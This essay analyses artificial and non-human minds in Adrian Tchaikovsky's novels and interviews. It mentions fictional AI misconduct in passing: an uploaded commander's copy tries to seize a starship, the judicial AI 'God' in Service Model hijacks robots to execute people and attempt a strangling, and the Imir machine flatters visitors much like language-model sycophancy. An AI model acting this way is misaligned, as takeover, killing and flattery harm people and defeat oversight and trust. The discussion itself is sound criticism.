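# Artificial minds in Adrian Tchaikovsky's novels and interviews

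## Tchaikovsky and the minds of Children of Time

Adrian Tchaikovsky (born Adrian Czajkowski in 1972) is a British writer of science fiction and fantasy, best known for novels told from the point of view of animals, aliens and machines. He studied zoology and psychology at the University of Reading and worked as a legal executive until late 2018, when he began writing full time. His first novel, the fantasy *Empire in Black and Gold*, came out in 2008 (Locus, *Adrian Tchaikovsky*, 2022). His degree influenced his books less directly than readers might expect. He said in *Human perception of time is one of the biggest limitations of being human* (Sutton, 2024) that he had been a poor student, that the course involved a lot of statistics and that he had started it hoping for "Magic Secrets of the Human Mind".

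*Children of Time* (2015) made Tchaikovsky well known. It won the Arthur C. Clarke Award, a British prize for science fiction, in 2016, and with its first two sequels it won the Hugo Award for best series in 2023, as the podcast The Science in The Fiction notes in *Adrian Tchaikovsky on Dark Ecology in 'Shroud'*. The sequels are *Children of Ruin* (2019), *Children of Memory* (2022) and *Children of Strife* (2026). All four novels are about uplift, the science fiction term for raising an animal species to human-like intelligence. The animals are spiders in *Time*, octopuses in *Ruin*, talking corvids in *Memory* and mantis shrimps in *Strife*. Avrana Kern, a scientist who becomes a computer program, appears throughout the series.

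### Starting from the senses

Tchaikovsky builds the world of a novel first and develops the plot and characters from it. In a 2025 discussion of his novel *Shroud* with John Knych's reading group, transcribed in Knych's *Adrian Tchaikovsky*, he explained that he starts a non-human character with its sensorium, the full set of senses through which it perceives the world. Different senses change every description, even for an animal as familiar as a dog. He then considers the creature's priorities. The spiders in *Children of Time* get theirs from evolution and society, while Rex, the dog soldier of *Dogs of War* (2017), has an artificial one, his bond with his master.

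From there Tchaikovsky works out what such a creature could do and what it would notice. Then he plays the part, a skill he attributes to years of role-playing games. The creature must not understand more than it plausibly would, but it shouldn't inherit human limits either, since many of his animals are better than people at something. He told Sutton that a fly may live far faster than we do and that a cold-blooded animal's sense of time might change with its temperature, an idea he has not yet used in a book.

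The philosopher Thomas Nagel raised a famous objection to all this in "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974). He argued that bats probably have experiences, but that their senses differ so much from ours that we cannot grasp how those experiences feel from the inside. He thought our chances were worse the less a creature resembles us. Tchaikovsky knows the argument and concedes a good part of it, agreeing that we can never know. But he told Knych that this is what imagination is for, and that it can still give us a "logically sound working hypothesis" of what it is like to be a bat or a spider.

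That answers less than it may seem to, because only part of the hypothesis can be tested. Claims about what a spider can detect and what it wants predict what it will do, but a claim about how its life feels predicts nothing further, so no observation could show it wrong. Nagel also anticipated the appeal to imagination. If I picture myself with webbed arms, catching insects in my mouth, I learn only what it would be like for *me* to behave as a bat does. Matthews (2023), in *Transparent Minds in Science Fiction*, is more sympathetic to the novelists, stressing that Nagel leaves imagination some role. Matthews adds that some blind people learn to navigate by echo and describe the result as something like sight, so the gap between two sensory worlds may not be fixed. Still, Tchaikovsky's "working hypothesis" is safest as a standard for fiction, where it distinguishes a spider whose behavior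 follows from its senses and needs from a human character in a spider's body.

### The spiders

*Children of Time* opens with a failed experiment. Kern, a scientist of a human empire at its height, is orbiting a planet that engineers have made fit for Earth life. She has a cargo of monkeys and a nanovirus, an engineered infection that alters its hosts' genes and drives them towards intelligence. A saboteur destroys her station and the monkeys burn up on the way down, but the virus reaches the surface and infects whatever lives there. It works best on *Portia labiata*, a small hunting spider that exists on Earth today, as Campbell points out in a review also titled *Children of Time*.

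Tchaikovsky allows himself "one big lie" in a work of hard science fiction. Here the lie is the nanovirus, which he needed to fit hundreds of millions of years of evolution into thousands. He insisted to Knych that everything the spiders do should still be scientifically plausible, and he thinks this gives the book its force.

Plausibility also determines which animals become intelligent. In Knych's second *Adrian Tchaikovsky*, a 2026 interview about *Children of Strife*, Tchaikovsky pointed out that intelligence takes a lot of resources and is often useless. An animal that survives on quick reflexes gains nothing from five more seconds of thought. Those that benefit tend to be in the middle of the food chain, where they must both hunt and avoid being hunted. *Portia* also hunts prey that can easily kill it. The virus in *Children of Time* infects everything, but a tarantula that catches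 it mostly just gets bigger.

In an early scene, a female *Portia* stalking a dangerous spider meets a male, recognises him as an ally and uses him as bait. Her descendants build cities of web, run by females, in which males have few rights and are sometimes eaten. The spiders also acquire a kind of memory that humans lack. They use the nanovirus's mechanism for passing information between hosts to hand down "understandings", pieces of knowledge, in body fluids such as sperm. According to Reboil's *Children of Time (novel)*, a wiki with a chapter-by-chapter summary, spider scientists racing to spread immunity during a plague find that a serum can carry understandings straight from one adult to another. A spider can then take on a skill that another spider learned, so the novel separates memory from the individual who first had it long before anyone runs Kern's mind on ants.

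### The ants

The same virus makes the ants formidable without making them conscious. Their colonies use fire, smelt metal, make glass and eventually attack the spiders' cities with flamethrowers. Reboil describes a colony as an unconscious difference engine, after Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, that solves problems as a whole without a hive mind. The blog A Very Public Sociologist (2024) likewise calls the ants' collective intelligence "non-sentient". Sentience here means the capacity to feel or to have experiences, though writers on science fiction often use the word loosely for intelligence. The ants solve problems without sentience or sapience, the capacity to reason and understand, both of which the spiders have.

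In one scene, a *Portia* watches ants perform what seems to be a religious dance around a crystal, which one of them touches with a metal wire. The dance stops as soon as a certain moving star drops below the horizon. The star is Kern's satellite, and the crystal is a radio receiver. The ants are responding to a signal, and only an observer with a mind could see their response as worship.

The spiders win their war with the ants by using chemistry. Wearing the scent of a beetle that ants ignore, spider warriors slip into a colony and release a compound that halts it. A scientist named Bianca then arrives with tame ants and loads new instructions, which spread through the enemy from ant to ant. This works because a colony's behaviour consists entirely of its members' responses to the signals around them, so anyone who controls the signals can program the colony. Generations later, a male named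 Fabian invents a general method for reprogramming colonies, turns one city's ants against their owners in mid-battle, and trades his monopoly on the method for equal rights for males. By the time the spiders reach space, they have ants that process images and a radio satellite that runs on ants.

### Hives without queens

Tchaikovsky also wrote these colonies as a reply to the standard hive mind of science fiction, in which a queen thinks and drones obey. Speaking to Knych as a "disgruntled student of biology", he called this an enormous misunderstanding. People put kings at the top of their own societies, he said, and assume that insects do the same, only more so. Among real ants and bees, every individual contributes to the decision, which he called almost a "democracy of ideas".

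The biologists Bert Hölldobler and Edward O. Wilson agree with Tchaikovsky that a colony has no monarch. Matthews quotes their book *The Superorganism*, which states that a colony has no overseer or "brain caste" and that its order comes from the separate programmed responses of its members. "Democracy" fits less well, because voters hold opinions and an ant doesn't need any to follow a scent. The novel's account is stricter than the interview's, because its colonies add up signals and none of their members has ideas.

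A distributed mind is a single aware mind made of many bodies or parts, none of which is in charge. Tchaikovsky reckons he has tried writing one half a dozen times. He said the attraction is that humans can conceive of such a mind but do not have one. In *Shroud* (2025), the aliens' intelligence depends on how many of them are within radio range. A lone alien can manage only a stream of single-syllable words, while a large enough gathering thinks on the scale of a planet. He took the idea from the pack minds of Vernor Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), which link up by sound, but used radio instead because he thought sound too slow to sustain a consciousness. This is slightly unfair to Vinge, because sound travels through air at about 340 metres a second, well above the speed of the fastest human nerve fibres, and it is the distance between members that slows a pack down.

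The closest comparison with the ants is Bees, a character in *Dogs of War*. Bees is a swarm that fights in the same squad as Rex, and like an ant colony it has no ruler and no single member that matters much. Unlike a colony, it is a person, with a recognisable personality and a sense of humour. Tchaikovsky calls it "a constant renegotiation" of what it is and what it is doing. He had not planned a large role for the character, but the role grew through *Bear Head* and then *Bee Speaker*. Bees and the ant colony are physically similar, since both consist of many small insects with no centre, and the novels offer no external test to explain why Bees is a person and the colony is a calculator.

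### Avrana Kern

Kern escapes the sabotage in a small orbiting pod. She puts her body into cold sleep and leaves an upload, a copy of her mind that runs on a computer, to keep watch. The computer is called Eliza. Fisch (2019), in *Revisiting a State of Nature*, an anthropologist's study of the novel, treats Eliza as a second self created when Kern uploaded her mind, whereas Reboil uses the name for the pod's own systems. Fisch also takes the name as an obvious reference to ELIZA, a 1960s MIT program that kept up a conversation largely by turning people's statements into questions. The allusion suits the character. When the last human survivors of Earth arrive some two thousand years later on an ark ship, the *Gilgamesh*, two voices answer them, one precise and machine-like, the other close to madness. The crew cannot easily tell how much of a person they are dealing with.

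Kern makes the mistake that Tchaikovsky's method exists to prevent. Her pod broadcasts mathematical problems to the planet, and when correct answers come back she announces, "I am your Creator. I am your God." She assumes that she is talking to monkeys. For generations she sends down instructions for building human technology and grows angry at how badly her creatures follow them. She has plenty of data about them, but she misreads it because she imagines a monkey's senses behind it. Then another Bianca, many generations after the first, transmits a picture, and Kern sees spiders. She goes back over centuries of stored conversations, now knowing that she was talking to spiders, and much of what had baffled her makes sense. Her next message is "I am here. I am here for you."

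The *Gilgamesh* later destroys the satellite, and Eliza with it. Kern is already running on a colony of a hundred million insects, and she wonders which part of her has died. Canavan (2019), in *We Are Going on an Adventure*, writes that by the end of the novel she has given up digital computing for the spiders' ant-based system, and that another instance of her is the operating system of a starship.

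This plot works only if a mind is a pattern that can survive a change of material, from electronics to insects, and a machine can read that pattern from a brain. A second upload in the book goes much worse. Guyen, the commander of the *Gilgamesh*, spends years copying himself into the ship's computer, and after his death the copy tries to take over the ship. Lane, the chief engineer, grows old removing it. Guyen's case suggests that uploading a tyrant is unwise, but it gives no reason to doubt that uploading works.

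### How the war ends

The humans need the planet, and the spiders live on it. Vitas, the ship's scientist, uses the prisoner's dilemma to argue against talks. In this game, each side does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. The ark carries the last of humanity, so in her view it cannot risk trusting the spiders. The humans attack, and the spiders board the ship, treat it much as their ancestors treated an ant colony, and release an agent into the air.

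The agent is a version of the nanovirus, fitted to the human brain, that permanently creates empathy between the two species. It does not kill anyone. The spiders escape the dilemma by altering the humans. Karst, the security chief who had vowed to burn the planet's surface, wakes up and calmly explains that the spiders are people. Holsten, the historian who is the viewpoint character for the human side, is horrified by the change in him. Holsten is infected too, and the two species go on to build a shared civilisation.

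Critics disagree about how to interpret this. In *Reimagining What It Means to be Human* (Reactor, 2024), the literary scholar Christian Haines sees a symbiosis that is an alternative to both conflict and tolerance. It rests on what the novel calls "the sheer inability to see those around them as anything other than people too". Fisch goes further and argues that the novel presents being human as an "ethically impoverished and ontologically stalled" condition, and that only an unmaking of the human can restart civilisation.

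The plot supports Fisch more than Haines's warm tone would suggest, since nobody on the *Gilgamesh* consents or is persuaded. "Unmaking" still seems too strong. The epilogue's humans have lost the capacity to see a spider as a thing, but they keep their own bodies, senses and abilities, which complement those of their spider crewmates.

Tchaikovsky told Knych that the series begins as a thought experiment in evolutionary biology, and that its questions about identity and instinct follow naturally from taking the animals' point of view seriously. Haines, by contrast, calls the book an allegory of cultural recognition, though he or she also insists in the same essay that the spiders are spiders and not metaphors. Fisch reads it as an intervention in political theory. Both critics may still be right, but neither relies much on the spiders' plausibility, which Tchaikovsky considers the source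 of the book's impact.

### Second thoughts about uploading

By 2026 Tchaikovsky had come to doubt the premise of Kern's survival. A passage in *Children of Strife* locates the self in the gut, the rush of blood, the hormones and the microbiome (the microbes that live in and on the body) as well as in the brain's neurons. When Knych read the passage out, Tchaikovsky confirmed that it expressed his own view. He said that the idea of uploading comes from the brain in a jar of 1960s and 1970s science fiction, and that it assumes a person is simply a brain. If you copied only the brain's electrochemical signals, he said, "you would get something out of that", but "it wouldn't be a self in any way".

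Research on the microbiome's role in thinking, which was just emerging when Tchaikovsky wrote *Children of Time*, did much to change his mind. Some years before the interview, he had also joined a project for scientists and novelists, in which the scientists were about evenly split on whether brain uploading would ever be possible. Language models have also soured him on simulated people, though for a separate reason.

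Tchaikovsky still thinks a mind could run on a machine, but he now thinks the machine would have to copy more than the brain. A good enough system might simulate the rest of the body too, and he thinks he could still write Kern's upload today, with some extra fudging.

The weaker claim, that the body influences the mind, is reasonably well supported. Matthews reports growing evidence that gut microbes affect cognition and social behaviour, and describes a school of cognitive science that treats thinking as inseparable from perceiving and acting. The stronger claim, that there is no self at all without the things on his list, does not follow. A course of antibiotics can disrupt someone's microbiome, and nobody concludes that they have become a different person. An upload without a gut might be a damaged or strange self, but still a self.

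Tchaikovsky's other evidence is even weaker. Jumping spiders and mantis shrimps behave in complex ways with very little brain, and crows seem to get more out of each gram of brain than humans do. He sensibly concludes that human brains may be laid out inefficiently, since evolution produces whatever works well enough. This is a reason not to judge minds by brain size, but it doesn't show that the rest of the body is doing the thinking.

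In *Children of Ruin* (2019), Kern is "a computer that believes itself human", in a line Matthews quotes. She spends more and more of her capacity trying to recapture real shock, surprise and delight, but she recovers emotion only when she interfaces with a living human. She already lacks roughly what Tchaikovsky said in the 2026 interview that an upload would lack, except that nobody in the book doubts she is someone.

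### Copies that part and merge

A mind that runs on a computer can be copied. When a member of Knych's group asked when a copy of Kern becomes its own person, Tchaikovsky distinguished between a new person and a different one. He said a copy that is not in constant contact with the original is a *new* person at once, even if the two are exactly alike. It becomes a *different* person as soon as it has any experience the original does not share, because everything that happens to us shapes us.

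Tchaikovsky's answer is hard to reconcile with the usual description of Kern as having achieved immortality. In *Children of Strife*, a review for the Science Fiction Research Association, Jelic (2026) calls it "cybernetic immortality" and asks whether Tchaikovsky treats the copies as clones or as different selves of one person. Jelic concludes that Kern ends up with a different identity from the scientist who set out to seed planets, which fits Tchaikovsky's answer well. But if a copy is a new person from the start, Kern did not become immortal, because the woman in the pod died there and was outlived by a successor with her memories.

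Copies of Kern also go out separately, change, and then pool their experiences into what Tchaikovsky calls "gestalt Kerns". He compares them to the alien organism of *Children of Ruin*, whose cells each carry a record of what they have been through and, when they meet, form one consciousness with a library of all those records. He calls this a convergent evolution of the artificial and the alien. By his own rule, each Kern has already become a person in her own right before she merges, but he did not tell the group whether she survives the merger.

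## Children of Memory and Children of Strife: talking birds and a simulated world

In *Children of Memory* (2022), Kern now has to decide whether somebody else has a mind. A copy of Kern travels on the *Skipper*, an exploration ship with a crew of spiders, an octopus, a human and Miranda. Miranda is an offshoot of the alien organism from *Children of Ruin*, and has the shape and memories of a woman who let it copy her. Two talking birds are also on board, and they insist that they don't think.

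### Gothi and Gethli

Gothi and Gethli are corvids, members of the crow family, from Rourke, a planet that human engineers failed to make fit for Earth life. Birds there mate for life, and each couple consists of two different kinds of bird. SelfAwarePatterns' blog review *Children of Memory* (2023) describes one kind as memorising impulsively but able to do little with what it knows, while the other reasons well but can't retain knowledge. Gothi records everything. According to SciFi Mind's *Children of Memory by Adrian Tchaikovsky for #SciFiMonth*, Gethli finds patterns in the records and explains how things work.

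The two birds pass fragments back and forth until they reach something like an answer. This is enough for them to join a starship's crew, speak a human language, crack jokes and, late in the book, help to rescue Miranda. If they are a mind at all, they are about the smallest distributed mind possible. The blog SelfAwarePatterns compares them to a single brain, with one bird as the frontal lobes and the other as the regions behind. The comparison is helpful because nobody expects every part of a human brain to be conscious in order for the whole to be conscious. The blogger doubts that such a split could have evolved as fast as the plot requires.

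Tchaikovsky told Knych's group in 2026 that Norse mythology inspired many of the names in the book. Trust Unlocked's blog essay *Thought and Memory Without a Thinker* identifies the models for Gothi and Gethli as Odin's ravens, Huginn and Muninn, whose names mean thought and memory. Odin uses the information his ravens bring him, but Gothi and Gethli have no one in that role.

### The birds' case against themselves

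Kern wants to know whether the birds are sentient. They give her riddles, Shakespeare and a formal denial, the core of which appears among the passages in Goodreads' *Children of Memory Quotes*. With the unstated steps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. Humans and other evolved "calculating engines" feel themselves to be sentient.
2. Enough investigation shows that this feeling is an illusion, which a complex series of neural interactions manufactures.
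3. So a creature's feeling that it is sentient is no evidence that it is.
4. Only complexity is left to go on. Either everything complex enough is sentient, whether it feels so or not, or nothing is.
5. The birds are complex enough, and they know that they don't think. So nothing is sentient.

If the birds' argument were sound, it would apply to us as much as to them. Kara.Reviews' *Review of Children of Memory* sums up their view of humans as algorithms running different software. If they were right, nobody would ever have been in pain, though many people would have been convinced that they were. Life might go on much as before, since we would still wince and apologise. But anyone who thinks cruelty is wrong because it hurts would need another reason to think so.

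The blogger SelfAwarePatterns calls the birds eliminative materialists, after the philosophers who hold that some of the mental states we ordinarily talk about do not exist. The blogger calls the option the birds reject panpsychism, the view that mind is present in everything. In the version Gethli offers Kern, only complex things would have minds, so panpsychism isn't quite the right name.

The last step is the weakest. The birds reject everyone else's sense of being sentient as evidence, then rely on their own sense of not being sentient. The step also shifts from feeling to thinking, which is sapience, and a creature that can construct this argument is reasoning, whether or not it feels anything.

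Step 2 is more respectable, and some philosophers, known as illusionists, defend a version of it. The usual objection is that an illusion is itself an experience, so somebody has to be there to have it. Illusionists reply that a brain can misjudge its own states without the misjudgment feeling like anything. That dispute is still open, but finding the neurons behind a feeling doesn't by itself show that the feeling is an illusion, any more than finding the moving molecules behind heat shows that nothing is hot. Step 4 also assumes that only the amount of complexity matters, when how a thing is organised might matter more.

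Elsewhere Gethli suggests, more humbly, that the birds may not really understand, that "it's all just parrot", and that they may never be able to find out. This is harder to answer. The birds feel that they understand until someone challenges them. Then their attention moves to the challenge and their apparent understanding collapses like a "house of cards", an expression Gethli has just used and cannot explain. This account is hard to reconcile with "We know we don't think", but it is better philosophy. People can have the same experience when they confidently start to explain how a zip works.

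Kern rules that the corvids must have "all the appropriate dignity of sentient creatures", in spite of their reasoning or because of it. "Because of it" is only half right, since good reasoning is evidence of sapience but not much evidence of feeling. The ruling still makes sense as a policy for someone who can't tell whether the two birds feel anything, because treating them courteously takes little effort and mistreating them would be a real wrong if they do. Tchaikovsky leaves the question open in the novel and, according to Trust Unlocked, only teases when people ask him.

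### Klein's reading

*Children of Memory* came out in Britain on 24 November 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT six days later. Readers soon connected the two. By mid-January, Munro (2023), in *Children of Memory by Adrian Tchaikovsky (Book Review)*, had compared the corvids' conversation to a person trying to fail the Turing test, which a machine passes if a judge cannot tell its written conversation from a human's. Munro ended the review by wondering how distant the novel's questions still were, now that ChatGPT could write an article about itself.

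Ezra Klein, a New York Times columnist who interviewed Tchaikovsky in February 2023, gave the best-known version of this reading. In the notes to The Ezra Klein Show's *Inside the Minds of Spiders, Octopuses and Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he described the novel as "ostensibly about crows" and called it the best fictional account he had read of what it is like to deal with a system such as ChatGPT, and perhaps to be one.

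Much of this holds up. Like the birds, a language model has taken in a huge number of human phrases and finds patterns in them. It can use an expression aptly and then fail to explain it, and it can argue fluently that it is aware or that it isn't. The LiveJournal post *Book Review* (2023) says that a few years earlier, most readers would have considered animals who joke about their own self-awareness obviously sentient. By December 2023, the reviewer thought ChatGPT could converse almost as well as the birds, so the jokes no longer settled whether the birds were sentient.

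The likeness is weaker in how the birds work. In each pair, one bird remembers and the other reasons, whereas a language model stores both its knowledge and its way of using that knowledge in the same set of numbers. A generative adversarial network might be a closer match, although its two programs train as opponents, while the birds are a couple. One program produces images, for example, and the other tries to tell them from real ones.

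The birds also had lives before they picked up human language, which they know is foreign to them. They see the world for themselves, and their ancestors had to survive on a harsh planet. When Gethli can't explain "house of cards", the bird says "No idea." Tchaikovsky's main complaint about language models, as he told Knych's group, is that they never give that answer. He overstates this, since models do sometimes decline to answer, but by his own test the corvids are not much like ChatGPT.

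The novel can't show what it is like to be such a system, because the birds are viewpoint characters. Telling a chapter from a character's viewpoint gives that character an inner life, even if the character denies having one, but it is uncertain whether a language model has any inner life.

Tchaikovsky cannot have been writing about ChatGPT, because a long novel is finished months before it is published. He could have known of earlier language models, since OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020 and critics were calling such programs "stochastic parrots" by 2021. But the book's references are older. The birds talk about the Turing test, another passage describes Eliza as an entity "designed to feign humanity", and he names two popular books on bird intelligence, Bernd Heinrich's *Mind of the Raven* and Jennifer Ackerman's *The Genius of Birds*. Corvids are clever and can mimic speech, so the question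 of parroting arises even without computers. Most likely he applied an old question about machines to a pair of birds, and ChatGPT later made it topical.

Tchaikovsky later used the birds' word, "parrot", as an insult. In a 2024 interview on Lux Capital's podcast *The Orthogonal Bet*, he called a language model a hugely expensive parrot with nothing inside that amounts to thought. Gethli worries that much the same is true of the birds, but Kern gives them the benefit of the doubt.

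### The colony that never was

On the planet Imir, the *Skipper*'s crew find what looks like a struggling human colony, founded by the ark ship *Enkidu*. Much of the story follows Liff, a girl of about twelve who lives near the town of Landfall. The crops are failing, and people blame enemies in the woods whom nobody has seen. Miranda and some companions move into the town in disguise, and she becomes Liff's teacher.

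Then the story begins to contradict itself. Liff remembers her grandfather, the *Enkidu*'s captain, though he died two hundred years earlier. In some scenes her parents are alive, and in others they are dead and she lives with a harsh uncle. The townspeople lynch the visitors, who then reappear at a different point in the colony's history.

The colony never existed. The *Enkidu*'s shuttle crashed on its first descent. An underground machine left by unknown aliens copied the minds of the people it found, simulated the settlement they might have built over generations, and has been rerunning the simulation ever since. When Miranda went down to the planet, the machine added her to the simulation too. She carries traces of many minds, so the machine split her companions off from her as separate people and kept trying to fit them all into the town.

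An ending like this can make everything before it feel pointless, and SciFi Mind found it a little disappointing, but Tchaikovsky clearly wants the colonists to matter. Liff has desires and fears, notices that her world contradicts itself, and tries to find out why. The crew are in no position to dismiss her. Kern points out that Miranda is an alien simulating a woman, and that she herself is a simulation of a different woman who spent far too long as ants. "We neither of us have much in the way of intellectual property rights," she says in the passage Munro quotes. If Kern survived being moved from a brain to a computer to a colony of insects, it would be odd to deny that Liff is a person just because she runs on a machine under a hill.

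The crew therefore ask whether they have a duty to rescue the colonists. Miranda frees Liff, who decides not to bring out the others and goes back in to contact the machine. By then Kern and Miranda believe the machine is also sentient.

A reader commenting on SelfAwarePatterns objected that the crew don't run the machine, so taking someone out should only copy that person and leave the original inside. Under Tchaikovsky's rule about copies, the Liff who gets out would then be a new person, and the original would still be trapped in Landfall. Liff is also unusual because in the simulated history she is the colony's last survivor, and for a long stretch she had the machine's full resources to herself. If that is what made her so vivid, the case for Liff doesn't necessarily apply to her uncle.

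### Alis and the answer-shaped objects

In *Children of Memory*, Liff knows from fairy tales that a strange power can keep its bargain exactly and still give you nothing like what you wanted. The stories she has read are about witches, but the novel says some stories call the same figure a genie, a demon or an artificial intelligence. In *Children of Strife* (2026), a researcher named Alis makes this kind of bargain with the machine on Imir.

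Alis enters the simulation to look for history. She is following an idea from *Children of Memory* that it has deeper layers, one preserving the ancient engineers who came to make Imir habitable and another, below that, preserving the machine's builders. She keeps finding more levels and societies, until they become absurd. Jelic writes that she spends a whole human lifetime going deeper, then learns that she never got below the surface and was exploring her own scenarios. She comes out traumatised and unable to tell the real world from a simulated one. When Tchaikovsky described her fellow researchers to Knych's group, he added "if indeed there are actual co-researchers".

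The machine adapts to whoever enters it, giving them something that looks like what they are looking for. Alis cannot tell from inside whether what she finds is real, because every test she runs is another request to the same machine. In *Children of Memory*, Kern and Miranda learned the truth about the colony by going down to the actual planet, where they found no ruins. Alis cannot make a similar check for builders who vanished long ago.

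A member of the group asked Tchaikovsky whether he had changed his mind between the books, since the simulated people in the earlier one had seemed real in a sense, while the later one stressed that such people were only simulations. He said it was probably inevitable that language models, and the "borderline fraudulent" claims people make for them, had "rather soured" him on that general area. While writing Alis's story he was thinking of ChatGPT and similar programs, which in his view have endless confidence and no knowledge. He said they never reply that there is no answer, because their makers built them to produce "answer-shaped objects in response to question-shaped objects".

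The phrase describes how a made-up reply can have the grammar and tone of an answer without any connection to the facts, but it fits the machine on Imir less well. Tchaikovsky said that the simulation knows what Alis wants and does not want to disappoint her, which makes it more of a flatterer than a guesser. Language models have both faults, and AI researchers call the habit of telling users what they want to hear sycophancy. But a flatterer has to know something about the person it flatters, so the machine on Imir can't be as empty as he takes ChatGPT to be.

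Tchaikovsky also gave a reason unrelated to his mood. He said the big difference within the text is a shift between what is real and what is true. He didn't define the terms, but the two plots suggest what he meant. *Children of Memory* is mostly about whether Liff is real. She can be, in the sense that she thinks and suffers, even though her memories of Landfall's history are false because Landfall never existed. In *Children of Strife*, Alis needs the simulation to be true, so that she can learn from it about people who lived outside it, and it can't provide that however lifelike its inhabitants are.

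So *Children of Strife* doesn't have to contradict *Children of Memory*. Tchaikovsky kept the machine consistent by rereading the relevant parts of the earlier book, where it already reacted to visitors. He also hasn't turned against artificial minds in general. Jelic reports that near the end of *Children of Strife* a character makes bodies for the AI entities that want them, as a second chance. But the earlier book's reasoning still applies to the people Alis meets. If the machine gave as much inner life to her invented ancients as it gave to Liff, her search created whole societies of real people and abandoned them each time she moved on to the next level.

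## Service Model: the robot valet Uncharles

Like Gothi and Gethli, the robot valet Uncharles denies thinking. He does so throughout *Service Model* (2024), a satire about the end of human society in which he is the hero. The novel was a finalist for the 2025 Hugo Award (Horton 2025, *Hugo Novel Ballot Review*).

Charles serves a man who never leaves his manor. Every morning he checks travel arrangements that nobody has made and lays out clothes that nobody will wear. He asks House, the computer that runs the manor, about a lady of the house who does not exist. One day he finds red stains on the car's white upholstery, traces them to his own hands, and discovers his master in bed with his throat cut. According to SuperSummary's study guide to *Service Model*, Charles replays his recordings and sees himself cut his master's throat during the morning shave. He finds no motive and no record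 of a decision.

Inspector Birdbot, a police robot, investigates aloud for the benefit of humans who aren't there. Charles keeps confessing, but Birdbot can't accept a confession without a motive and records the death as an industrial accident. House then takes back the valet's uniform and name, which belong to the manor, and sends him to Diagnostics.

There he meets the Wonk, who poses as a diagnostician and names him Uncharles. She tells him that he has caught the Protagonist Virus, which gives robots free will, and that killing his master was his first free act. Uncharles rejects the diagnosis and wants another job as a valet. The Wonk hopes to find self-aware robots and build a better society with them, according to Publishers Weekly's *Service Model* (2024). She also wants to know why the old society fell. In a passage quoted in Brett's *Review of Service Model*, she hopes the robots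 rebelled, because a collapse caused by economics, climate or plague would be "pointless". She is a human in disguise, which readers guess almost at once but Uncharles doesn't notice until the end.

### The queue and the library

Tchaikovsky drew some of his inspiration from Douglas Adams's *Hitchhiker's Guide* series. In Bishop's interview *Dystopian Sci Fi Books*, he recalled a starship on a dead planet that keeps its passengers in suspended animation while it waits for a delivery of lemon-soaked paper napkins. Nobody is left to make them, but the ship reasons that a new civilisation will probably arise and invent them. Tchaikovsky wanted to explore that mixture of complete logic and complete nonsense, and most of the places Uncharles visits work this way.

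At Diagnostics, hundreds of broken robots stand in a queue that hasn't moved in years. The real diagnostician explains that one case needs authorisation from a human official of Grade Seven, none of whom exist any more, and every other case has to wait behind it. Dawn's *Service Model* (2025) calls this a circular logic, since human decrees created the shortage and only humans could amend the decrees. A human clerk would have set the case aside, but nobody gave these robots a rule for what to do when the person named in a rule no longer exists.

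With Diagnostics frozen, the computer at Central Services sends Uncharles to Data Compression instead. There, a machine crushes whole robots into small cubes, though the name suggests a way of fitting a robot's memory into less space.

White-robed robots from the Central Library Archive break through the wall and destroy the crusher, because they regard destroying information as an inexcusable crime. Uncharles and the Wonk later find the robots' headquarters, a fortress in a mountainside. In a passage on Goodreads' *Service Model Quotes*, a librarian explains that the founders saw the collapse coming and built the robots as monks, to carry human learning through a new dark age. The zealous monks copy incoming records across a "data gap" to keep out electronic contamination, and they allow no duplicates. The Chief Librarian offers to preserve Uncharles's memories on condition that it then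 deletes Uncharles.

Then the collection appears on a screen. The librarians have broken it into binary digits and filed all the zeroes before all the ones. Every digit is still there, but the information was in their order. A sorted archive of *n* digits shows only how many of them are ones. That number has *n* + 1 possible values, so the archive now holds at most log₂(*n* + 1) bits of information. For a trillion digits, that is about 40 bits, enough for a five-letter word.

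Uncharles points out that the digits could in theory be reassembled in any order, so the Library already contains countless versions of his memories. By the same reasoning, it would contain every false history of the world as well as the true one. The Chief Librarian freezes, and the other librarians begin walking into the furnaces.

The scene borrows from Jorge Luis Borges's story "The Library of Babel", about a library that holds every possible book, where readers can find nothing they can trust. Tchaikovsky titled this part of the novel 80RH-5, which the blog review *'Service Model' by Adrian Tchaikovsky* decodes as "Borges". The blogger also reads the book as partly about how hard alignment is (getting an AI to do what its makers want). That fits the Library, where the robots kept the digits but lost what the founders cared about. It fits Diagnostics less well, because the robots there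 understood the rule perfectly, but the officials it depended on were gone.

### Who killed the master

Uncharles eventually reaches God, a judicial AI that speaks through a puppet judge on mechanical arms. God says there is no Protagonist Virus and no robot ever became self-aware. God itself killed the master by taking control of Charles through a flaw in his firmware, the built-in software that runs his body.

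The collapse had started with automation. Robots took over people's work, but those in power still insisted that a person's value depends on what they produce. A growing part of the population therefore had no job, no income and, officially, no worth, and nobody provided for them. In another passage, an AI estimates how people behaved while a neighbouring society failed. Forty-five per cent didn't know or thought the news was fake, thirty per cent knew but considered it somebody else's problem, and twenty per cent cheered or made money from it. The remaining five per cent deliberately helped it along and had far more influence than their numbers suggest.

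God's task was to enact justice according to its makers' ideology. It sentenced the surviving privileged people to death and used their own robots to carry out the sentences. It calls this "malicious compliance", meaning obeying an order so exactly that the person who gave it suffers.

God then takes control of Uncharles again and makes him strangle the Wonk. She tears off her helmet and he sees a human face. He shuts down his electronic communications, which God needs to control him, and tells the other robots in the room to do the same. Afterwards he and the Wonk use a tank to destroy God's transmitters, but they leave God running as an adviser. The Wonk governs from behind a curtain so that visiting robots will think a powerful AI is giving the orders.

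### Are the robots to blame?

Tchaikovsky says he set the novel up to look like a story about relying too much on technology. In Nautilus' *What We Misunderstand About Robots*, a 2025 interview, he said he hoped readers would instead conclude that what matters is what people do with technology and where they put their priorities. "Do you punish the guilty or protect the innocent?" he asked. He added that the robots' presence did not cause the collapse of society in the book.

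God is the result of a society choosing punishment. Some of the people it kills may well deserve blame, since they lived in comfort while others lost everything, but their deaths help none of the people they abandoned. Uncharles and the Wonk could punish God in turn, but they only take away its means of killing. Publishers Weekly describes this as a quest for justice that turns into an appreciation of mercy.

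Many reviewers have read the book as the warning that Tchaikovsky says it isn't. Library Journal attributes the collapse to humans becoming too dependent on robots. GeekDad's *'Service Model' by Adrian Tchaikovsky* (2024) sees a lesson for AI designers in how well-meant inferences add up to a disaster without an evil genius behind it. A blog review, *Service Model* (2025), reads the book as a comment on misplaced faith in tools to think for us. The novelist K.J. Charles, writing on Goodreads' *Service Model*, enjoyed it as a scream at people to stop handing everything that makes them human over to machines.

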